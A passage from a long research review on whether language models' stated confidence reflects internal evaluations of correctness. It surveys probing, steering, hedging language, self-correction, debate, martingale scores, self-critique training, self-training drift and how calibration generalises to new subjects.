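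The order of the layers fits the second hypothesis. Information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. This can't be the only route, because each block left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, blocking the link between the colon and the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the roughly one hundred tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, erasing the stored state at the line break also had no effect. Its written reasoning already contained much of the same information, especially in the last token.

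The stored state contains more than token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the 38% measures how well the activations predict stated confidence, not how well they predict correctness. On the same trivia questions, stated confidence was worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

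These experiments are evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that a model makes up a plausible number when asked for one. They are still consistent with a weaker sceptical view, that the model reports a real internal evaluation but the evaluation is not very accurate.

### Two directions at right angles

Miao and Ungar reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that Qwen2.5-7B has the information it needs for a calibrated rating but does not use it when it writes one. They trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence, then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in around 4,000 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so the probes' directions were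 nearly as unrelated as random ones.

A cosine near zero is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose a model had only two activations, with a correlation of 0.8, and that accuracy depended on the first and stated confidence on the second. The ideal probes would have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of zero, yet confidence and accuracy would still have a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting the average activations of low cases from those of high cases would instead give directions proportional to (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), with a cosine of 0.98.

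Miao and Ungar ran further tests that largely answer this objection. They extracted ten directions for each property and tried to predict one property from the other's directions. These predictions explained at most 5.6% of the variation, whereas they would explain 64% in the two-activation example. The link between confidence and accuracy in this model was therefore weak but not absent.

They also compared directions computed as differences between averages, and the result depended on the prompt. When they told the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem, the cosine reached 0.26. When they told it to give a rating and then solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, meaning that the direction of higher confidence pointed partly towards lower accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading. They read the activations at the end of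 the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instruction to solve the problem seems to have been enough to cause the effect.

To fix this, the researchers first use a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem. They then steer the model by the amount that, on average, produced a matching level of stated confidence in earlier trials. The table shows the effect on maths problems.

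| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Steering reduced calibration error by a factor of between 3 and 11. But the probe had been trained on answers graded for correctness, and its estimate was already a usable confidence before steering. Steering made the model report a number computed by an outside system. This result supports the view that self-evaluation needs an outside check at least as strongly as it supports the optimistic view. The analysis of directions also used a model straight from pre-training, which had never been rewarded for accurate ratings. If the incentive view is right, that model's ratings should not reflect what it knows.

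### How both results could hold

The two papers don't directly conflict. Kumaran and colleagues show that a rating draws on an evaluation stored after the answer, but not that the evaluation is accurate. Miao and Ungar find little connection between ratings and accuracy, but they read the activations before the model had produced an answer to evaluate.

They also built their steering direction in a way that would hide a connection. They collected ratings for each problem under eleven different instructions, one of which told the model to assume it was probably wrong, and then compared high and low ratings *of the same problem*. This removes the effect of difficulty, as they intended, but also any tendency to give higher ratings to problems the model can solve. The remaining difference mostly reflects being told to sound more or less sure. Kumaran and colleagues did not test such instructions,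 and say it is unknown whether the wording would alter the stored evaluation or only the final step of putting it into words.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran, the Google DeepMind study's lead author, examined what the stored evaluation represents. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. In a separate step, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted both about equally well.

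The activations showed the same imbalance. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe placed just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had received the request to make one. A probe for correctness at the same position reached 0.66, and the two probe directions had a cosine of −0.01. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a similar ordering. Its probe, trained just after the answer to predict the model's later verdict on that answer, correlated at 0.91 with the verdict, 0.60 with stated confidence and 0.46 with correctness.

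Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to commit to an answer. A simpler explanation is that stated confidence is the model's estimate of its correctness, and the model withholds an answer when that estimate falls below some threshold. Confidence would then predict the model's decisions almost perfectly, however poor the estimate was. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64 in the models that did not reason first) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither.

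That argument works only if the noise in the rating doesn't affect the decision. If a model wrongly judges an answer to be doubtful, the same misjudgement can both lower its rating and lead it to withhold the answer. The remainder would then consist of misjudgements, which would predict decisions but not correctness, and this is the pattern Kumaran found. The results therefore fit an honest but inaccurate estimate and a separate readiness to commit equally well. On either reading, the rating predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

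### Confidence that affects behaviour

An internal epistemology also requires that confidence change what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this by steering Gemma 3 27B while it chose between four answers and an option to abstain. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, and about a quarter to a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

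Part of this effect follows almost by definition from the method. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so adding that direction should make abstaining less likely. Abstaining more often also raised accuracy only slightly. The model got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and 59.2% when steering made it answer only a third.

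GPT-4o also adjusted its behaviour to an explicit threshold, though not accurately. When told to answer only if it was more than 46% confident, it abstained half the time even at 80% confidence, as estimated from token probabilities. In all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers found no further information about correctness in Gemma's activations that helped to predict its choices (an AUROC of 0.51).

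Similar signals seem to influence reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a direction derived from stated confidence also controls how readily a model abandons a line of reasoning and how many further answers it proposes. A direction derived from backtracking, however, did not change stated confidence.

### Whether hedging words carry the signal

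Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have to rely on phrases such as "I think" or "possibly". In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether such phrases match a model's own uncertainty. For each claim in an answer, they take the gap between how decisive the wording sounds and how often the model's other sampled answers agree with the claim. The score is 1 minus the average gap. Suppose an answer states Barack Obama's profession flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, and his year of birth hesitantly, with a decisiveness of 0.4. If all the samples agree with the first claim and 90% agree with the second, the gaps are 0 and 0.5, and the score is 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

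*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of this measure that weights every level of agreement equally and gives a model that never hedges a score of 0.5. Without special instructions, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, so their wording carried almost no information about their uncertainty. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when the researchers picked the best prompt for each set of questions.

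The MetaFaith method uses longer instructions, written by another model, that tell the model to reflect on its own confidence. These made the model's language more faithful to its own uncertainty, improving scores by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request 83% of the time. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy instead made the language less faithful. On one set of factual questions, they cut GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.21 and 0.13.

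These scores depend on how people understand the phrases. A model might use "perhaps" differently from English speakers but still consistently, so a user or a program could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 question sets. For each phrase, they calculated the average sampling agreement of the sentences in which a model used it. If a model uses "I think" consistently and the phrase accompanies 80% agreement on trivia, it should accompany about 80% on science questions too.

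For GPT-5, these averages predicted the agreement behind new sentences with an average error of 0.11 on the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases differed little in average agreement, with a spread of only 8% of the mean within a set of questions. If a model's hedges all accompany similar levels of agreement, the model will be consistent, but readers will learn little from which hedge it uses.

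Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between sets was 0.88, but it fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. A reader can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but very little from which hedge it chooses. MetaFaith-style instructions made the phrases even less distinct in the four models tested, although they improve how well the wording matches human expectations.

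Both studies estimate a model's uncertainty from repeated answers, so they have the same limitation as semantic entropy. The results favour the sceptics' view that a model's language about certainty is only loosely linked to its own state, but this could change. According to *The Value Axis* (2026), Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that a single direction in the activations controls how uncertain a model sounds, and that adjusting it reduced hallucinations.

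### A test on larger models

Nearly all the evidence from activations comes from models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, mostly answering without written reasoning. An experiment on a much larger open model could distinguish between the four views by directly changing the internal signal of correctness and measuring whether the rating changed.

The researchers would first collect right and wrong answers to questions that other models find equally hard, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting how hard a question is. If a probe placed just after the answer then did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, the model would have little internal signal of these errors to report, and only an outside check could catch them.

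If the probe worked, the next step would be to pair each right answer with a wrong one of similar stated confidence and replace only the part of the activations that carries the correctness signal. On the optimistic view, a wrong answer's rating should rise when it receives the signal from a right one. If the rating stayed the same, the information would be present but unreported, as Miao and Ungar argue. Researchers would need to test both the probe's weights and the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers, since Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that a good probe can fail for steering. In a reasoning model, they would also have to replace the signal throughout the written reasoning, where Magistral had a second copy of it.

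Repeating the experiment after training with a calibration reward, such as the one Damani and colleagues used, would test the incentive view. If the view is right, the probe should be about as accurate after training as before, but the replacement should change the rating much more. If the probe also became more accurate, the reward would have improved the model's internal signal of correctness, which the incentive view does not predict.

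## Whether further rounds of self-assessment improve calibration

Recursive self-assessment is based on the hope that a model with only a rough internal estimate of whether it is right might improve that estimate by working on it further. The model can reason for longer before it states a confidence, review an answer it has already given, or evaluate the confidence it stated. Researchers have tried each of these, usually for no more than five extra rounds. Some versions improved calibration, while others made models more confident in the same mistakes.

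### Reasoning for longer before stating a confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* has the best evidence that extra thought improves calibration. The researchers compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base models. Each model worked through a question, assessed its confidence step by step, and then chose one of ten confidence ranges. On trivia, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart (ECE of 0.029 against 0.084), although their accuracy was almost the same. On a harder set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 got fewer answers right (57% against 64%) but was still better calibrated.

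To find out when the improvement happened, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at eleven points, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models generally became better calibrated as their reasoning progressed. The non-reasoning models showed no steady improvement, and some got worse.

The researchers then edited the written reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it answer again from the edited version. For the third and fourth rows of the table, they also left out the model's assessment of its confidence.

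| Reasoning the model could see | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, harder questions | AUROC, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

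Removing the passage in which the model assesses its own confidence, the closest thing here to an added layer of self-assessment, made little difference to calibration. On the harder questions, ECE even fell slightly. Removing the passages in which the model considers alternatives or changes direction worsened calibration much more. A model that has considered a rival answer and found it nearly as good has a reason to be less sure. Similarly, P(True) improved when models could see several of their own attempts.

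The edits do not fully isolate the effect of considering alternatives, because removing the alternatives also makes the reasoning sound more certain, and the model may have responded to that tone. Removing the hedges also led the model to give almost every trivia answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%. These ratings were too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than its usual ratings did.

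Models without reasoning training could use the same method. GLM-4's ECE on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029 when the researchers gave it three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning. But adding the word "Wait" to the end of a reasoning model's work to make it continue did not reliably improve its calibration.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached a more negative conclusion. They took 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings were on average 6% too high with no reasoning and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. On a second task, judging the strength of evidence that various substances cause cancer, the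 excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small token budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget of 24,576. Web search raised the model's best accuracy from 45.0% to 88.3%. This gain may overstate how well the model weighs evidence, because the IPCC prints each label directly after its statement, where a search could find it.

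In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was less overconfident when it reasoned most than when it answered directly. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked the model 47 trick questions with four different instructions about how much to reason. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 percentage points when it answered directly and by only 25 when it reasoned most, because its accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while its average confidence barely changed, from about 95% to 98%. Hiremath and Hiremath nonetheless argue that reasoning can make a model overconfident, so their paper appears to support Lacombe and colleagues.

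The argument rests instead on the ECE, which they report as 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a little reasoning and 0.015 with the most. These figures can't be right, because ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy across all the bins, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap, which was at least 0.245 throughout. Only 42% of the experiment's responses were usable, and a model that hedged instead of giving a number would have dropped out of the results.

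The two larger studies are easier to reconcile because they measured different things. In the trivia experiments, models rated their own answers. Lacombe and colleagues asked models how confident climate scientists were in a statement, and a model can be quite sure that the scientists' confidence was low. Reasoning may also affect the two tasks differently. Someone answering a trivia question has to choose among candidates, so more thought tends to bring up alternatives, whereas someone assessing a plausible scientific claim may mostly think of reasons why it is true, each of which makes the evidence seem stronger. Neither study tested this explanation, but it fits the finding that removing alternatives did the most harm.

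### Reviewing a finished answer

Asking a model to check its work is an older idea, known as self-correction. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues cite that result in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) and note that some earlier successes depended on access to the correct answers. They looked for tasks on which self-correction might work without such help.

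One task was the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The model receives a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false" and must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the list. The other tasks included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and gave a final one.

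The table shows results for two of the five models. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Task and model | Right before review | Right after review | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 73% |
| SAT, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 1% | 58% |
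| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 38% | 20% |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0% | 47.8% | 23% | 27% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% | 12% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 23.5% | 52% | 19% |

On SAT, the models fixed most of their mistakes and kept nearly all their right answers. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini lost half of its right answers and still improved, because it had five times as many wrong answers to change. A review raises accuracy only if

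share wrong × rate of fixing > share right × rate of losing

At the same two rates, a model that started with half its answers right would have lost about 16 percentage points. The reviews were poor at preserving right answers when the model had no easy way to check them. However, these figures do not show that the models changed right answers more readily than wrong ones, because a wrong answer can also change into another wrong one.

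Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easily a solver could verify an answer to each kind of BBEH problem. Self-correction produced larger gains on the kinds rated easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

These experiments measured accuracy, whereas Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined how repeated review affects confidence. They gave the MMLU exam to two small models, Llama 2 7B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In each round, the model commented on its previous answer and revised it, and the researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities. They report that ECE rose over the rounds and that answers given with high confidence became less accurate.

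This is weak evidence about better models. With plain prompts, Llama 2's ECE stayed below 0.7, and the other model's was higher. A model that guessed on four-option questions and was always certain would have an ECE of 0.75, so the reviews could not have made calibration much worse. Llama 2 was better calibrated when it reasoned before answering.

Huang and colleagues also tried correcting the confidence with temperature scaling, but they report the result inconsistently. In the abstract, they recommend a correction after every round. In the results and conclusion, they find that a single correction after the last round gave the lowest ECE, and that correcting after each round left it relatively high. The detailed results are the better guide, and they make sense because a correction is fitted to the ratings a model gave at one point, and another review changes those ratings.

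### Debates that make both sides surer

In a debate, a model has to consider an opponent's arguments as well as its own. Only one side can win, so the two sides' confidence in winning should add up to 100%. A higher total shows overconfidence, even if researchers don't know who deserved to win. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models on policy questions. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

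| Opponent and information | First speech | Second speech | Last speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with the odds stated as 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

By the end of the debates between different models, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides put their chance above 75%. Stating the odds removed most of the overconfidence but did not stop it from growing, although the last increase in that version, of 1.3 points, could easily be random variation.

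Confidence rose partly because each model stated it just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. The newest argument in its context therefore always favoured its own side. A careful debater would allow for the speech the opponent was also writing. Confidence of winning a debate also differs from confidence in a fact, and each model was instructed to argue for one side. In a comparison that Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

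### Changes of mind that the model could have predicted

The debaters' confidence rose so regularly that an observer could have predicted the rise. Such predictability is a sign of poor reasoning even when nobody knows the right answer. As in the reply to Hume's regress, a model that can foresee a change in its confidence should make that change at once, so the changes it still expects should average zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

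He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test. They record a model's belief b before and after a step of reasoning, over many questions, and fit a straight line to the changes:

change in b = β₀ + β₁ × starting b + error

The Martingale Score is β₁, the estimated slope of the change in belief against the starting belief. Suppose a model starts at 20%, 50% and 80% on three questions and ends at 17%, 50% and 83%. The changes are −3, 0 and +3 points, so the slope is 6/60, or 0.1. The model has moved further in whichever direction it already leaned. A score of zero means that the change has no linear relationship with the starting belief.

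The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. When models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These figures are per step, so if every step had a slope of 0.103, a 20-point difference between two starting beliefs would grow to about 33 points after five steps.

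Telling models to think critically barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. All three negative scores came from telling models to stick to their initial belief, which should have produced the highest scores. All three were for judgements of scientific papers, so the score may not work as intended there.

A model can get a positive score even when reasoning improves its beliefs. Suppose it gives 60% to claims that are true 80% of the time and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. If reasoning leads it to revise these to 80% and 20%, it becomes perfectly calibrated, yet its score is 2, far above any in the study. A positive score shows that the model could have given a better first belief, but not whether the revised belief is better.

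He and colleagues therefore compared the scores with accuracy. In forecasting, models and instructions with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, even after the researchers controlled for the choice of model or instruction. At a score of 0.04, forecasts were typically worse than always answering 50%. The researchers did not establish the same link for scientific papers. The correlation does not show that holding on to a first belief caused the bad forecasts. Also, GPT-4o estimated the strength and direction of the models' beliefs from their reasoning.

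They also had copies of a model debate each other. On forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero, but the estimates were much less precise than those for step-by-step reasoning. Even the score furthest from zero, −0.093, was not statistically reliable, so these results don't show that debate is better than step-by-step reasoning.

### Reviewing the confidence itself

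The recursive proposal requires a model to judge whether its confidence in an answer is right, rather than to improve the answer. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with five rounds of self-critique, using four models and six sets of questions. In each round, the model saw its earlier attempts, looked for gaps and ambiguities in its reasoning, and revised its answer and its confidence.

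The extra rounds made calibration and discrimination worse on factual questions and improved them only slightly in maths. Whether confidence rose or fell depended largely on the model. Llama became less confident from round to round, while Qwen became more confident. A shift that depends mainly on which model is reviewing carries little information about whether a particular answer is right. It also breaks the martingale rule, although the Martingale Score would not detect it if every confidence moved by the same amount, because the slope would be zero.

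Zong and colleagues then trained a model on about 2,000 critiques written by a different model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o compared the model's reasoning with a reference solution and explained whether the model's confidence was too high or too low. For comparison, they also trained the model to state 80% confidence for answers that had been right and 20% for those that had been wrong. The table shows results on yes/no questions that require combining several facts.

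| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no review | 65.1% | 0.226 | 0.612 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique | 62.9% | 0.238 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on right/wrong marks | 66.4% | 0.193 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on critiques | 69.0% | 0.179 | 0.644 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no review | 58.5% | 0.261 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, self-critique | 57.6% | 0.278 | 0.541 |
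| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on right/wrong marks | 61.1% | 0.235 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on critiques | 66.8% | 0.176 | 0.630 |

The critiques helped, unlike self-critique, but much of the improvement in ECE probably came from better answers. The second model's accuracy rose by 8.3 percentage points and its ECE fell by 8.5, which is roughly what would happen if an overconfident model answered more questions correctly with the same confidence. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that its ratings improved. On simpler factual questions, the critiques made almost no difference to Qwen. Simple marks without written explanations also produced a good part of the gain.

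Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), a training method from Liu and colleagues, comes closest to a working second layer of self-assessment. The model predicts how well its stated confidences match the agreement among its sampled answers. An accurate prediction adds weight only to answers whose confidences match better than average, so it cannot compensate for poorly matched confidences.

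Liu and colleagues trained both models on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a factual question set. On other PopQA questions, the match between stated confidence and sampling agreement was 0.82 for Llama after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.85 with the second rating. For Qwen, it rose from 0.75 to 0.85. Qwen's large overall improvement came mainly from other question sets, where ordinary reinforcement learning had often made the match worse than before training.

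The added weight never falls below its level in ordinary training, so it also makes the match with sampling agreement count for more relative to other training goals, such as correctness. Some of the gain over ordinary training could come from that extra weight, regardless of what the model had predicted. The results against accuracy were mixed, so the second rating mainly helped the models report how consistent they were.

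The same researchers chose training questions by asking the model to rate how well the wording of each answer matched its internal confidence, then keeping the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. Training on these questions gave Qwen a match of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for randomly chosen questions. But the Brier scores comparing sampling agreement with accuracy were slightly better (lower) with random questions, at 0.18 against 0.19 for Qwen and 0.23 against 0.26 for Llama.

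### Models that train on their own answers

Researchers can also feed a model's judgements back into it by training it on what it wrote. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on those answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. They tested each version on 600 exam questions and measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters.

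The original model was extremely overconfident, with 57% accuracy and an average confidence of 96%, so the researchers used marked answers to fit a temperature to it and applied the same temperature to the later models. After five rounds of self-training, accuracy had barely changed (57.3% to 56.7%), and neither had AUROC (0.711 to 0.704), but confidence had risen by about five percentage points relative to accuracy. Self-training had mostly made the model's confidence more extreme, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of its answers had fallen from 87% to 80%.

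This does not follow from self-training as such. Suppose a model gives answer A with a probability of 60% and answer B with a probability of 40%. Training on an answer of A pushes the model's score for A up by an amount proportional to 0.4, and training on an answer of B pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.6. The average push is

0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0

so the probabilities should not drift in either direction. Sumit and colleagues traced the drift to two common shortcuts that upset this balance.

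When writing its answers, the model chose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. If a single token has a probability of 96%, the model always picks it. Training then raises that probability slightly every time, without the rare large reduction that would follow from picking a different token. This applied to 73% of the tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so the effect reinforced itself.

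The other shortcut mattered more. It was to train on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that particular answer. When the researchers dropped both shortcuts, the variety of the model's answers stayed constant over the rounds, though they ran this version only once. In that run, the model's confidence on the exam questions drifted the other way, towards underconfidence, which the simple argument doesn't predict.

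As a safeguard, some methods keep only the answers a model is most confident about, on the assumption that these are the most reliable. In a single run, this made calibration worse. Keeping the more confident half left the model overconfident by 4.6 points, whereas keeping a random half left it almost unchanged. Selecting answers this way in effect counts them as correct because the model is confident in them.

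Training on two sampled answers to each question instead of one improved discrimination. After five rounds, AUROC was 0.742, compared with 0.704 for the standard method. The two answers could disagree, which preserved alternatives. Confidence was too low, but adjusting the temperature can largely fix that. Replacing half of the model's answers with correct ones from the question set did not reliably improve AUROC, so outside information does not automatically produce better confidence. However, those correct answers were to trivia questions, while the test used exam questions.

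Sumit and colleagues also found that they could adjust the temperature after each round without new labels. They chose the temperature that made the model's predictions as spread out, on average, as those of the calibrated original. For nearly every training method, the resulting ECE was within 0.01 of what new labels would have given. The method still needs labels to calibrate the original model, because it can only restore an earlier calibration.

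### What the useful rounds added

The number of rounds explains very little of these results. The rounds that helped gave the model something its first rating had lacked. Reasoning produced alternative answers, checking a SAT solution used a different method from finding it, and GPT-4o's critiques drew on a reference solution. RLMF compared the second rating with measured agreement between samples. When the model only reviewed the same answer again, whether its confidence rose or fell usually had little to do with whether the answer was right.

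The debating models became more confident of winning even after reading their opponents' speeches, so new material alone was not enough to improve their calibration. A review can improve calibration only if an unfavourable finding can lower the model's confidence, and arguing for one side works against this. In a SAT problem, by contrast, one unmet condition is enough to reject the answer, however confident the model was.

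These findings support only limited use of recursive self-assessment. A second pass is worthwhile when the model can check its answer more easily than it produced it, or when it has not yet considered the alternatives. For a half-remembered fact, five rounds of self-critique made results worse on average, and a search would be a better use of the effort. None of these experiments tested a third layer that rates the second. The second layer has so far shown clear benefits only in training, where researchers could compare its ratings with something they had measured.

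## Whether trained calibration carries over to new subjects and longer tasks

Researchers can train a model's confidence only on tasks whose results they can measure, but users also ask about other subjects and assign work that takes dozens of steps. If a system has an internal epistemology, its confidence should reflect its limits there too. In experiments so far, a model's ability to estimate how consistently it would give the same answer has carried over best. This estimate is useful, but it misses errors the model makes every time.

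### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with the probability they gave to the correct option. After training, confidence read from their activations had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the gain may come from reading activations instead of asking for a number.

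The researchers then examined what the trained confidence was following. They compared it with accuracy and with the consistency of the model's answers:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option, right or wrong, and 0 when it spreads it evenly. In medicine, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, the order was reversed, with 0.84 for consistency and 0.99 for accuracy.

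Whether confidence followed accuracy or consistency seems to depend on how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test problems were very similar to the training problems, whereas the medical ones came from different specialities. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead. The confidence of models trained on science or medicine followed consistency on every test. Across individual questions, distance from the training data had a correlation of 0.49 with how much closer confidence was to consistency than to accuracy.

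Yax and colleagues compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because it is a property of the model's own state and is available for any question. Knowing one's accuracy on familiar topics is more like third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model's results. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy only later. This partly answers the sceptics, since what carries over is information about the model itself, although that information concerns how firmly the model holds an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

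Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on the question is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but a confidence based only on consistency must be the same in both cases. If 90% of such firm answers are right, the best single confidence is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 87%. That is correct on average, but far too high for the one question in ten where the favoured option is wrong. In a new subject where only 60% of firm answers are right, the model would still give 87%, although its average accuracy would be 59%.

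Qwen3.5-9B behaved much like this in medicine. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing. An accuracy below 25% means that the model chooses a wrong option more often than the correct one, and a model that could detect this would have reason to choose a different option.

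Semantic entropy also fails to detect false answers that a model gives consistently, and the model's activations may contain no information that distinguishes a firm false belief from a true one. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might do better, but this study did not test them.

### Results on new tasks

Other training methods improve confidence estimates on new tasks, though often they improve only calibration or only discrimination. *EpiCaR* had models attempt competition problems from MATH, then trained them to reproduce their correct solutions and to answer yes or no when asked whether one of their solutions was correct. It then tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using the probability they assigned to "yes" as their confidence.

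| Model | Accuracy after training | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.6% | 0.545 | 0.645 | 0.841 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3-3B | 21.5% | 0.527 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.020 |
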